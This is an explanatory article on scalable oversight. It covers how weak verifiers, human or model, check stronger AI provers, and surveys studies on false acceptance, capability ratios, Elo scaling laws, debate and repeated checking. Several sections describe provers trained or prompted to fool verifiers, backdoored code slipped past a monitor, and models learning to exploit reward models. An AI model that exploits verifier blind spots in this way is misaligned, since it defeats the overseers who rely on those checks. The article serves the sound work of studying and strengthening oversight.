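# Methods for keeping weak verifiers reliable against stronger provers

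## What does it mean for a weak verifier to withstand a stronger prover?

In computer science, a prover produces an answer and a verifier decides whether to accept it. The terms come from the theory of interactive proofs, a branch of complexity theory in which a powerful prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a claim is true. In AI, the prover is usually a language model that gives an answer with supporting reasoning, and the verifier is a person or a second model. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) describes the prover as powerful but untrusted and the verifier as trusted but limited.

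Developers often use the strongest model they can get to check other models' work, but this approach fails for the strongest model itself. People already face work that they cannot read through. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis (an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers) that he had worked out with the company's model Claude. According to the Associated Press article *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, the collaboration produced more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge presented the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors.

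### One problem, two provers

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) show the difficulty with a much smaller case in *Variation in Verification*. They asked several models how likely an even sum is when two people each pick a number at random from the first six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The sum is even if both numbers are odd (25 of the 36 cases) or both are 2 (one case), so the probability is 26/36, or 13/18.

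Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, listed the cases correctly but then added up all of them, including the odd sums, and got a probability of 1. The verifier, a larger model called Qwen2.5-72B, identified the contradiction, calculated the correct answer of 13/18 and rejected the solution. GPT-4o, a stronger prover, left out the pair of 2s and got 25/36, but its reasoning was otherwise tidy. The same verifier called this solution logically sound and accepted it, even though it had just calculated the correct answer when checking Llama's solution.

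Accepting 25/36 was a false acceptance. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong work that a verifier accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct work that it rejects. Machine-learning papers usually report the true negative rate, which is one minus the false acceptance rate, and the true positive rate, which is one minus the false rejection rate. False rejections occur even when the verifier is much stronger than the prover. In another case that Zhou and colleagues describe, the tiny Qwen2.5-3B correctly answered 1/3 to a puzzle about swapping coloured balls, but the verifier, GPT-4o, calculated 1/5 and marked the answer wrong.

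A study has to report both the false acceptance rate and the false rejection rate, since a verifier can bring either one to zero by rejecting everything or accepting everything. The share of accepted work that is correct is a poor substitute for these rates. If a verifier rejects 5% of correct work and accepts 40% of wrong work, and the prover is right half the time, about 70% of the accepted work is correct. If a stronger prover is right 90% of the time and the false acceptance rate doubles to 80%, that share rises to 91%, even though the verifier now catches only 20% of wrong work, down from 60%.

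A verifier can correctly reject an answer by luck, so Recchia and colleagues score separately whether a model's verdict is right and whether the flaw it names is the one a human expert found.

### Error rates and guarantees

Soundness and completeness are claims about every case that could arise, whereas an error rate describes only the work a study sampled. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives strict definitions of both. Completeness means that on every problem the honest prover gives a correct solution and the verifier accepts it. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution from any prover in the same family of models. Neither people nor neural networks meet that standard, so Kirchner and colleagues test a relaxed version, in which the verifier accepts most correct solutions from an honest prover and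 few incorrect ones from an adversary whose optimisation is limited.

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) certify a review if it accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, whatever the prover does, and accepts a true claim from an honest prover with probability at least 1 − γ. In one example, a conference organiser must decide whether a schedule is free of conflicts. If the schedule must meet J requirements and the organiser checks one at random, a faulty schedule fails the check with probability at least 1/J. This holds however clever the model that wrote the schedule is, because the model cannot predict which requirement will be checked.

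A language model that catches 95% of errors on a benchmark offers no comparable guarantee, because it may always miss a particular type of error. Each additional check strengthens a guarantee by making false acceptance less likely, but it also makes it more likely that a true claim will be rejected, because human checkers make mistakes and honest provers sometimes answer badly.

### When checking is easier than solving

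A weak verifier can withstand a stronger prover only because checking an answer can take much less computation than finding it. Factoring is the standard example. In September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, found the factors of RSA-260, a 260-digit number from an old code-breaking contest. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) puts the computation at about 4,900 days on a single graphics processor, worth some $414,000. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* explains that checking the result takes one division of RSA-260 by the 130-digit number Lu posted. A wrong factor leaves a remainder no matter who proposes it, so a few lines of code can safely check a prover of any ability.

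Formal proof checkers, programs that test each step of a proof written in a formal language, have the same property. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) says that "a proof checker cannot be flattered." The weak point is the translation into formal language. Zhang and colleagues note that the formal theorem may differ from the informal claim someone wanted to prove.

For many tasks, checking an answer is no easier than producing one. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, observes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Proposing that people eat only bison and broccoli takes one sentence, but finding out whether the diet is good for them would take years. Wei adds that preparing an answer key or a thorough set of test cases beforehand can make a slow check quick.

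Written reasoning, such as the solutions to the prime-number problem, usually falls between these extremes. The verifier has to follow the argument or redo it, and Zhou and colleagues found that model verifiers tend to redo it by writing their own solution and comparing the two. This makes checking hardly easier than solving, and the verifier's own mistakes lead it to reject correct solutions. On hard problems, 39% of the false rejections contained such a mistake.

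### Measuring the capability ratio

The capability ratio describes how much more capable the prover is than the verifier. Researchers measure it by training compute, model size or Elo rating, but each measure is incomplete.

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Kirchner and colleagues used provers and verifiers from the GPT-4 family, with the verifier's pretraining compute ranging from one ten-thousandth of the prover's to an equal amount. Within one family, compute is a good measure of relative strength because the models share a training recipe and differ mainly in scale. It is much less useful across families, because newer recipes get more out of the same compute and companies often don't publish the figure. Pretraining compute also leaves out anything that comes later, such as special training in how to check or extra time to reason.

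Parameter count is easy to look up for open models, but it can be a very misleading measure of strength. On 181 mathematics problems, Zhou and colleagues measured a success rate of 93.8% for Qwen3-4B, which has four billion parameters, and 95.2% for GPT-4o. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, but Zhou and colleagues assume 100 billion active parameters in their cost estimates. If that is about right, GPT-4o has 25 times as many active parameters as Qwen3-4B and scored 1.4 percentage points higher.

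An Elo rating summarises a player's wins and losses against other players, and every 400 points of difference in rating multiplies the odds of winning by ten. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) use general ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers, and separate ratings for each oversight task. The general rating covers closed and open models, but Engels and colleagues acknowledge that it may partly reflect what voters like in an answer. It may also fail to predict skill at a given task, which can stay flat over a range of general ability. A task rating measures that skill directly, but it is calculated from the same contests between verifier and prover whose outcomes one would like to predict.

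A single number, such as a capability ratio, cannot capture a verifier's domain knowledge or how its blind spots differ from the prover's, so it means little unless the task is specified. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a model verifier did well on graduate-level chemistry and physics questions, but its verdicts were near chance on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder collection of expert questions. The paper attributes the drop to missing domain knowledge. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) also found that results depended on the task. On TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions, error detection improved as the verifier's advantage over the answering model grew (a correlation of 0.63). On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, the correlation was a negligible 0.12, and the best detectors were models of the same size from a different family.

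### The tolerable capability ratio

The tolerable capability ratio is the largest capability ratio at which a verifier's error rates stay under stated limits, on a stated task and for a stated amount of optimisation by the prover. Write T for the task, α and β for the limits on false acceptance and false rejection, and B for the prover's optimisation budget. Then:

R\*(T, α, β, B) is the largest R for which a verifier meets two conditions. Its false acceptance rate is at most α against every prover that is up to R times as capable as the verifier and spends at most B on getting wrong work accepted. Its false rejection rate on honest work is at most β.

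This is a working definition. Few experiments vary both the ratio and the budget, so a published result usually covers only one point or a small range of this function.

The limits depend on the stakes, and β rules out a verifier that is safe only because it rejects nearly everything. The task alone can determine whether a verifier withstands a stronger prover. R\* has no upper bound for factoring, but a verifier without trial data on the bison diet may fail even against a prover no more capable than itself.

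Studies leave the budget B unstated more often than any other parameter. It might be the number of attempts the prover can choose from, or the number of steps it trains against the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues, for instance, count the reinforcement-learning steps (rounds of trial, reward and adjustment) that a prover needs before its wrong solutions score as high as an honest prover's correct ones, and they follow the attacks for up to 8,000 steps. A verifier that withstands 8,000 steps may still fail at step 20,000. Zhang and colleagues instead assume a prover with unlimited computing power. Their soundness guarantee holds for any R and any B, but it applies only to tasks that supply checks with a known chance of exposing a false claim, and most tasks do not.

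### Three grades of test

In the mildest kind of test, the verifier faces ordinary mistakes. Zhou and colleagues drew solutions from 15 models, balanced correct and incorrect ones where possible, and asked each model to judge them. The solutions were generated without regard to the verifier, so the optimisation budget was zero.

In a harder test, the prover writes n solutions and submits the one the verifier scores highest, a procedure known as best-of-n. This selection alone can make a verifier with a low error rate unreliable. If a verifier accepts 5% of wrong solutions and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of 64 wrong solutions is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. Real errors are seldom independent, so the chance will be lower on some problems and close to 100% on others. Kirchner and colleagues ran a balanced version of the test, in which half of the n candidates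 were correct, and recorded how often the top-scoring one was correct.

The most demanding test is to train the prover to fool the verifier in use. Kirchner and colleagues reward a "sneaky" prover for solutions that are both wrong and convincing. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) also gives the sneaky model the correct answer, so it can avoid that answer without having to solve the problem. A prover trained this way shifts its errors to wherever the verifier is weakest. *Odds Law* (2026) therefore defines a worst-case false acceptance rate, the highest rate that any generator of wrong answers can reach against a fixed verifier. It warns that a verifier that distinguishes right from wrong answers well on average can lose that ability once the generator optimises for acceptance.

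Some studies instruct a model to defend a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues ran two such stress tests, and the verifier rejected most of the false defences. A model prompted to deceive has not practised against the verifier, so its failures are weak evidence about what a trained deceiver could do. Tests with trained deceivers are also limited, because a longer or different attack might succeed where one failed within its training budget.

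### Questions for every method

A method meant to help a weak verifier may improve accuracy at one capability ratio but lose that gain as the ratio grows or when the prover adapts. For example, it might cut false acceptances from 30% to 15% against one prover but make no difference against a prover ten times as capable, where the rate stays at 80%. Or it might work across a wide range of ratios when provers make only ordinary mistakes, but fail within a few hundred steps of training a prover against it. A method raises the tolerable ratio in the full sense only if its gain survives both a growing ratio and an adaptive prover.

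Five methods might help a weak verifier withstand a stronger prover. The verifier can spend more computation on checking, by reasoning longer or examining the same work several times. It can cross-examine the prover, asking about particular steps before it decides. Several different verifiers can judge the same work, in the hope that one notices what another misses. An overseer can check a random sample of cases against ground truth, meaning correctness labels it trusts independently of the prover and verifier. Developers can also retrain the verifier repeatedly on the incorrect work that fooled it, letting the prover adapt after each round.

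## How fast does checking fail as the prover gets stronger?

To judge any method for helping a weak verifier, we first need to know how much reliability the verifier loses without help. Zhou and colleagues used 15 language models as both provers and verifiers. The provers made only ordinary mistakes, but the loss in reliability was still large.

### Fifteen models checking one another

Fourteen of the fifteen models were open, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and came from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. The other was GPT-4o. The problems came from three domains: 2,347 mathematics problems, from school exercises to olympiad questions; 1,196 college-level multiple-choice questions on 14 subjects; and 901 problems in reasoning with ordinary language, including logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. Every problem had a known answer that the verifiers could not see.

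Each of the 15 models answered each problem 64 times. The share of a model's answers that were right measured its problem-solving ability, and the average of that share across all the models measured the problem's difficulty. A verifier then read one complete solution, wrote out its reasoning and judged the solution correct or incorrect.

Strong provers fail mostly on problems that are hard for everyone, whereas weak ones also fail on easy problems, so a drop in detection as provers get stronger could be due mostly to harder problems. To control for this when measuring false acceptance, Zhou and colleagues kept only the problems on which every prover had given at least one wrong solution. They drew one wrong solution per prover for each problem and averaged the results over eight such draws.

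The verifiers still did far worse against the stronger provers. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those by Qwen3-32B. The same increase appeared in all three domains and for nearly every verifier. The verifiers also accepted most correct solutions, and almost all of them when the prover was strong. Even if Qwen2.5-72B had accepted every correct solution by Qwen3-32B, a model with less than half as many parameters, it would have judged only 58.5% of a balanced sample correctly, compared with 50% by chance.

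Those two provers differ in more than strength, since Qwen3-32B comes from the same developer as the verifier. *Verification Mirage* (2026) gives some reason to think this matters. Six models judged their own and one another's wrong answers to questions about medical images, without knowing which model had written them. Even after adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how easily each prover's errors were accepted, the odds of acceptance were higher when the wrong answer was the verifier's own. Models from the same family may share some of that weakness. But in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, verifiers from the other families also did worse against stronger provers, so family resemblance can't be the whole explanation.

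Errors in the answer key could also exaggerate the decline. Suppose the key is wrong for 1% of problems. If a prover is right half the time, about 1% of its answers marked wrong are actually correct. If it is right 95% of the time, about 16% are. A verifier that accepts these correct answers is counted as fooled. Zhou and colleagues rechecked the answers marked wrong with other software and two language models, which catches correct answers in an unusual format but does not fix errors in the key. A few such errors would still explain only a small part of a fall from 68% to 17%.

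### Why stronger provers' errors get through

Zhou and colleagues' case studies suggest that strong provers make internally consistent errors. A weak prover often contradicts itself, as Llama did when it listed the odd sums and then counted them as even. A strong prover that overlooks a case early on carries the omission through the rest of the solution, so a verifier that looks for contradictions finds none. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on selected examples, not on an experiment that varied the consistency of otherwise similar errors.

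The share of errors a verifier catches can also fall for a simpler reason, even if the solutions become no more convincing. As a prover improves, it stops making the mistakes that are easiest to avoid, and those are often the easiest to spot. Suppose a weak prover makes 100 errors, 80 obvious and 20 subtle, and the verifier catches 80% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, or 66 in all. A stronger prover makes only 20 errors on the same problems, 2 obvious and 18 subtle, and the same verifier catches 3.4 of them on average. The share of errors caught falls from 66% to 17%, although the number that get through halves, from 34 to about 17.

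*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models this idea mathematically. It assigns a separate false acceptance rate to each wrong answer, so a verifier's overall rate is an average over the wrong answers a particular prover tends to give. A verifier can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss most of its own prover's errors. Testing on planted mistakes, or on mistakes collected from an older model, may therefore make a verifier look much safer than it is.

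Software tests offer a cleaner demonstration, because a test suite only runs the code and compares outputs, so well-written reasoning cannot sway it. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examined programs that 17 models had written for HumanEval, a set of short coding tasks. The original tests served as the verifier, and a larger set of tests supplied the ground truth. The share of wrong programs that passed the original tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Ranking the models by coding ability gave almost the same order as ranking them by this share (a correlation of 0.97), and ten models on a second set of tasks gave a similar result. The stronger models' wrong programs more often failed only on inputs that the original tests left out.

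For verifiers that give a score, part of the problem may be easy to fix by adjusting the passing score for each prover. A reward model, for example, is a network trained to rate answers, and its user sets the passing score. Iyengar compared 19 reward models on mathematics solutions by two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. At a fixed passing score, 16 of the 19 let through more wrong answers from the larger model. The larger model's answers had scored higher whether they were right or wrong. When Iyengar reset the passing score for each prover so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 let through more wrong answers from the larger model, about what one would expect by chance.

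The same thing may explain some of the losses in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, where acceptance of correct work also rose with the prover's strength. A stricter verifier might reject a few more correct solutions but catch many more wrong ones. But a verifier that only labels work correct or incorrect has no passing score to adjust, and neither does a fixed test suite. Resetting the score also requires a sample of already graded answers from the new prover. Iyengar's comparison involved only two provers, both from one family.

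### How much a stronger verifier helps

A better verifier may help little when the prover is strong. Zhou and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o as verifiers of solutions from a weak, a medium and a strong prover (Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-72B). They measured how much more accurate the accepted solutions were than the prover's solutions as a whole. GPT-4o had its largest advantage on problems of medium difficulty with the weak and medium provers. With the strong prover, keeping only the accepted solutions improved accuracy by at most about 10 percentage points, and the choice of verifier made little difference.

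This is partly arithmetic, because a prover that is right 90% of the time leaves only 10 points to gain. But the two verifiers' rejection rates also converged. Both missed more errors against the strong prover, and in language reasoning both rejected fewer than half of the wrong solutions. The 7-billion-parameter model rejected more of them than GPT-4o, which stayed slightly ahead overall only because it accepted more of the correct solutions.

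The same filter can help a weak prover more than a strong one. On a set of fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than Gemma2-9B, but only 2.5 points more accurate after GPT-4o had filtered both models' solutions. The smaller model made more mistakes, but GPT-4o caught a larger share of them.

How much a verifier gains from being better at solving problems depends on how hard the problems are. Zhou and colleagues measured verifiers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct work accepted and the share of wrong work rejected. On problems of medium difficulty, balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with the verifier's problem-solving ability. On hard mathematics problems it levelled off at around 65%, and on hard problems in the other two domains it hardly changed.

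As problems got harder, verifiers accepted fewer correct solutions but showed no steady trend in rejecting wrong ones. This pattern has exceptions. Iyengar found that a model checking software repairs was more lenient on easy tasks, while the two verifiers in Zhou and colleagues' study that reasoned at length caught more errors on easy problems. Those two also did worse as provers got stronger.

GPT-4o was the strongest verifier in the comparison, and developers have since released much better models. The experiment shows that replacing a small open verifier with GPT-4o helped little against Qwen2.5-72B, but not how well a verifier much stronger than its prover would do.

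### What is left among the accepted answers

To illustrate these rejection rates, suppose a prover gives 10,000 answers, of which 5% are wrong, and the verifier accepts 98% of the correct ones. Then 500 answers are wrong, and the verifier accepts 9,310 of the 9,500 correct ones.

If the verifier rejects 68% of the wrong answers, 160 get through, and about 1.7% of the accepted answers are wrong. If it rejects 17%, 415 get through, and about 4.3% of the accepted answers are wrong. With no verifier, 5% would be wrong.

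The rejected answers also matter if someone has to review them. In both cases the verifier rejects 190 correct answers. At the higher rejection rate it also rejects 340 wrong ones, so most of its rejections are right. At the lower rate it rejects only 85 wrong ones, so more than two thirds of its rejections are mistakes. A reviewer may reasonably start to ignore the rejections, which would remove the little protection the verifier still gave.

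### Skill as a function of general ability

Zhou and colleagues' results show a steep fall but give no rule for predicting how a verifier would do against the next prover. Engels and colleagues propose one. They treat oversight as a game that either the verifier or an adversarial prover wins, let 15 models play both roles against one another, and give each model one Elo rating as a verifier and another as a prover. If V is the verifier's rating and P the prover's, then:

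probability that the verifier wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((P − V)/400))

Equal ratings give each side an even chance, and a verifier that is 100 points ahead wins 64% of the time.

The second part of the model connects skill at the game to general ability, which Engels and colleagues measure by Chatbot Arena rating. They assume that the relationship has three stages. Below some level of general ability g₁, a player cannot play the game at all, and small improvements make no difference, as with a toddler at chess. Between g₁ and a higher level g₂, skill rises in a straight line. Above g₂ there is nothing left to gain, as with two perfect players of tic-tac-toe, who always draw. If s₁ is the skill rating on the lower plateau and m is the slope, the rating at general ability g is:

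- s₁, if g is at or below g₁
- s₁ + m(g − g₁), if g is between g₁ and g₂
- s₁ + m(g₂ − g₁), if g is at or above g₂

A slope of 2 means 100 points of general ability add 200 points of skill at the game, and a slope of 0.5 means they add 50. Engels and colleagues first tested the model on a simple counting game with a known winning strategy. They had language models write programs to play it, and the ratings showed all three stages, with some scatter among the weaker models.

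They then fitted curves for four oversight games: Debate, Mafia, Backdoor Code and Wargames. In Debate, two models act as provers and argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, acting as the verifier, reads the transcript and picks a side. The main test used TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Judges improved with general ability, but the debaters' rating stayed flat. Engels and colleagues expected this from an adversarial format, presumably because a stronger model argues both the true side and the false side better. Two other question sets gave similar results, but on a fourth, BoolQ, the curves were mostly flat for judges too.

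| Game | Prover's skill as general ability rises | Verifier's skill as general ability rises |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | flat | rises |
| Mafia | rises | rises faster |
| Backdoor Code | rises steeply | rises only slightly |
| Wargames | mostly flat | rises |

In Backdoor Code, which looks worst of the four games for the verifier, the prover's slope reflects general coding skill more than any growing difficulty of detection. To win, a prover had to produce a valid entry and get it past the verifier. Stronger provers won more often because more of their entries were valid, but they were no more likely to deceive the verifier with a valid entry. Verifiers also started from a higher level, and even the strongest provers barely won half their games against the weakest verifiers.

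The flat line in Debate is consistent with the steep losses that Zhou and colleagues found. Their verifiers read one solution with no rebuttal, whereas a debate judge also hears an argument against the false answer.

### What an improvement in checking is worth

The model of Engels and colleagues can also put a price on a method that helps the verifier. They do not take this step themselves, but it needs only a little algebra. Suppose both players are on the sloped part of their curves. Let v and p be the general ratings of the verifier and the prover, mᵥ and mₚ the slopes of their curves, and a and b constants. A method that adds L points to the verifier's skill gives:

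V = a + mᵥv + L

P = b + mₚp

Suppose the verifier has to win with probability w. By the Elo formula, V must then exceed P by at least c = 400 × log₁₀(w/(1 − w)), which is about 382 points for a 90% win rate. The strongest prover that the verifier can tolerate has a general rating of:

p = (a + mᵥv + L − b − c) / mₚ

The tolerable gap is this rating minus v. L appears only once, divided by mₚ, so the method widens the gap by L/mₚ. With L = 100, the gap grows by 200 points in a game where the prover's slope is 0.5 and by 50 points in a game where it is 2.

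One can estimate L from an experiment by comparing the verifier's odds of winning before and after a method is applied: L = 400 × log₁₀(new odds / old odds). A method that cuts the verifier's losses from 30% to 15% of games adds about 154 Elo points. If each wrong solution in Zhou and colleagues' mathematics results counts as a game, the fall in the rejection rate from 68% to 17% corresponds to a loss of roughly 406 points. A method that adds 100 points would raise the rate only from 17% to about 27%.

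This calculation leaves out correct work, so the false rejection rate has to stay the same before and after. In Debate, the judge must choose one of two answers, so the win rate combines both kinds of error and cannot replace separate limits on each.

The verifier's slope also matters when both sides improve. If each gains D points of general ability, the verifier's lead changes by (mᵥ − mₚ) × D. With a slope of 0.5 for the verifier and 1 for the prover, the verifier's lead shrinks by 100 points when both gain 200. A method that adds 100 points to the lead would offset that loss once, but the next 200 points of progress would require another method that adds as much. If the verifier's slope is steeper than the prover's, the verifier gains on the prover without such methods.

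### When the prover's slope is near zero

As mₚ approaches zero, L/mₚ grows without limit. At a slope of 0.1, a 100-point method widens the tolerable gap by 1,000 points, and at 0.05 by 2,000. If the slope is exactly zero, the prover's general ability has no effect on the outcome, so the verifier meets its target against provers of every strength or against none. An extra 100 points then matter only if they let the verifier meet a target it would otherwise miss.

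These enormous gaps are unreliable estimates because the models that Engels and colleagues tested spanned only 274 points of general rating, from 1103 to 1377. A curve that looks flat over that range might have a true slope of 0.05 or 0.2, and the tolerable gap at 0.05 is four times the gap at 0.2. Some fitted slopes were slightly negative, and Engels and colleagues treated them as zero in later calculations because they considered the true curves essentially flat.

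A flat stretch may also be the lower plateau of the three-stage curve. In that case provers look harmless until they are capable enough to start improving at the game, and the flat part of the curve gives no warning of this. It would be good news if the prover reached its upper plateau first, because further progress would not help it. If the verifier reached its own upper plateau first, using better models as verifiers would stop helping while provers went on improving. Engels and colleagues chose between a straight line and a line with a plateau by how well each fitted the data, with a penalty for extra parameters. This comparison would miss a bend just outside the tested range.

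L may depend on the prover, although the derivation treats it as a constant. A method might add 100 points against provers that make obvious mistakes and almost nothing against provers whose remaining mistakes are subtle. If the gain falls by 25 points for every 100 points of prover ability, the effect is the same as adding 0.25 to the prover's slope. Detecting this requires measuring the gain against several provers of different strength, since a single before-and-after comparison gives only one value of L.

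Engels and colleagues told their provers to act deceptively but did not train them to, partly because many of the models were proprietary. Training can change the results considerably. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifiers that supply the reward in reinforcement learning, concludes that learned verifiers lose accuracy as the model in training changes. In one experiment it cites, a reward model resisted direct searches for inputs it would overrate, but a model trained against it still learned to exploit it. The review also finds that the harm from a verifier's errors depends less on how often they occur than on whether the model in training can find one and repeat it. An Elo rating from games against untrained provers reflects only how often the verifier errs.

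## Can a weaker verifier catch up by thinking longer or checking more often?

A verifier weaker than its prover can make up some of the difference by using more computation to check the work. It can reason for longer before giving a verdict, which may let it find errors it would never catch in a quick reading. It can also check the same work several times from scratch and combine the verdicts, which gives it more chances to catch errors it already finds some of the time.

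### Longer reasoning in one check

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, tested both approaches on mathematical proofs. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, then among the strongest models, attempt 80 recent problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the Putnam competition and similar contests. They kept 200 of the solutions, containing 1,860 steps, and 52 human annotators marked each step as correct or incorrect. Annotators marked a step incorrect if it relied on an earlier mistake or used a theorem without meeting its conditions. The first round of grading averaged 90 minutes per solution.

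The verifiers then marked the same steps. Pandit and colleagues scored the verifiers by balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the share of correct steps accepted (a) and the share of wrong steps rejected (b), or 2ab/(a + b). The score is low if either share is low. Llama-3.3-70B accepted 98% of the correct steps but rejected only 10% of the wrong ones, so its balanced F1 was 18 out of 100, although the average of the two shares is 54.

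Three of the verifiers, all from OpenAI, have a setting for how long they reason. Two are open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, with roughly 20 and 120 billion parameters. All three did better at high effort:

| Verifier | Balanced F1 at low effort | Balanced F1 at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 59.69 | 70.93 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 61.46 | 74.64 |
| GPT-5 | about 76.4 | 85.83 |

The small open model at high effort beat the large one at low effort by more than 9 points. When both used low effort, the large model led by less than 2 points. Between these two models, longer reasoning substituted well for size. But neither matched GPT-5, even when they reasoned at length and GPT-5 reasoned briefly. At high effort, gpt-oss-20B still accepted 43% of the wrong steps, about twice GPT-5's 21%.

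The gap is smaller for whole solutions, because a verifier can reject a bad solution by catching any one of its wrong steps. On that task gpt-oss-20B scored 83.3, almost the same as gpt-oss-120B, and GPT-5 scored 89.5. But gpt-oss-20B still accepted 23% of the flawed solutions, while GPT-5 accepted only 6%.

These accuracy gains were measured on a fixed set of solutions that the provers wrote without regard to any verifier, so the experiment doesn't test an adaptive prover. The scores at each effort level also combine all three provers. Claude Sonnet 4's errors were the easiest to catch and Gemini 2.5 Pro's the hardest, and longer reasoning may have helped much more with Claude's errors than with Gemini's.

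### Why a majority vote added nothing

To test whether repeated checking helps, Pandit and colleagues had gpt-oss-20B check each solution 32 times at low effort. They repeatedly drew groups of 4 to 16 runs and took a majority vote on every step. The larger groups did no better than a single run. The researchers suggest that a proof has to be followed step by step, so spending more time on each step helps more than making several rushed judgements.

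A simpler explanation is the voting rule itself. Suppose a verifier catches half of the errors 60% of the time and the other half 40% of the time. One run catches 50% of errors on average. A majority vote of 15 independent runs catches the first half 79% of the time and the second half 21% of the time, so the average is still 50%. Voting makes the verdicts more consistent, but it only helps with errors that a single run would catch more often than not. Weak verifiers miss most errors in hard proofs, so a vote can easily confirm their mistakes.

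*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of combining the same kind of repeated check on 300 human-graded solutions to olympiad-level problems. Only solutions with full marks counted as correct. A majority vote again changed almost nothing, but rejecting a solution as soon as any run found an error raised the score steadily as the number of runs increased.

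### The arithmetic of reject-if-any

The reject-if-any rule, also called pessimistic verification, accepts work only if every check accepts it. Suppose the checks are independent, and each misses an error half the time and wrongly rejects 5% of correct work. Eight checks would all miss an error with probability 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%, but the rule would reject a correct solution with probability 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%.

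The independence of repeated checks is doubtful, because the verifier may lack a fact it needs or make the same wrong assumption every time it reads the proof. Suppose it misses 20% of errors no matter how often it checks, and a single check misses 50% of errors overall. A single check must then miss 37.5% of the other errors. If those misses are independent, the false acceptance rate after k checks is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375ᵏ.

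| Number of checks | False acceptance, all errors visible | False acceptance, 20% of errors invisible | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| 2 | 25% | 31% | 10% |
| 4 | 6% | 22% | 19% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 20% | 34% |
| 16 | 0.002% | 20% | 56% |

When some errors are invisible to the verifier, the false acceptance rate cannot fall below 20%. Nearly all of the reduction in false acceptances comes from the first few checks. Going from four checks to eight lowers the rate by less than 2 percentage points but makes the verifier reject another 15% of the correct work.

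The rule also lets users adjust how strict a yes-or-no verifier is, which they otherwise couldn't do, by changing how many runs must report an error before it rejects work. A majority vote requires more than half of the runs to report an error, while reject-if-any requires only one. Some of the gain from reject-if-any therefore comes from being stricter rather than from being better at telling right from wrong.

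### Gains and costs on olympiad proofs

Huang and colleagues also tried progressive verification, a version that uses less compute. The verifier first reads the whole proof. If it finds no error, it checks each half separately with the full proof as context, and then each quarter. It stops at the first round that finds an error, so obviously bad proofs need few checks. With three rounds, a proof gets at most seven checks.

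| Verifier | Method | Balanced F1 (out of 1) | Cost per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | one check | 0.78 | $0.0060 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12 checks, reject-if-any | 0.87 | $0.0714 |
| GPT-5-mini | progressive, up to 7 checks | 0.85 | $0.0143 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | one check | 0.52 | $0.0013 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 checks, reject-if-any | 0.77 | $0.0175 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | progressive, up to 7 checks | 0.79 | $0.0049 |

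With twelve checks, the weaker Qwen model almost matched one check by GPT-5-mini but cost nearly three times as much. Only the progressive version made the weaker model slightly cheaper for the same score. Many systems that write proofs still rely on plain repetition. Huang and colleagues note that DeepSeekMath-V2, which checks its own proofs, runs 64 parallel checks on each candidate.

For GPT-5-mini, progressive verification cut false acceptances from about 32% to 16%. By the earlier Elo formula, this would have been a gain of about 160 points if the false rejection rate had stayed the same. But false rejections rose from 8% to 14%, a loss of about 120 points by the same formula. If making a verifier stricter raises the odds of false rejection as much as it lowers the odds of false acceptance, only about 40 points of the gain came from better discrimination.

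That estimate may be too harsh, because some of the rejected solutions were wrong. Huang and colleagues reviewed samples of solutions that the human graders had passed but the progressive verifier had rejected. Of 20 rejections by GPT-5-mini, 10 identified a critical error that the graders had missed, 6 identified a minor one, and 4 made no sense. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 made no sense. On this test, a strong verifier's false rejection rate therefore partly reflects grader errors, while a weak verifier's extra rejections are mostly its own mistakes. Huang and colleagues did not review rejections from a single check in the same way, so the gain after correcting for grader errors is unknown.

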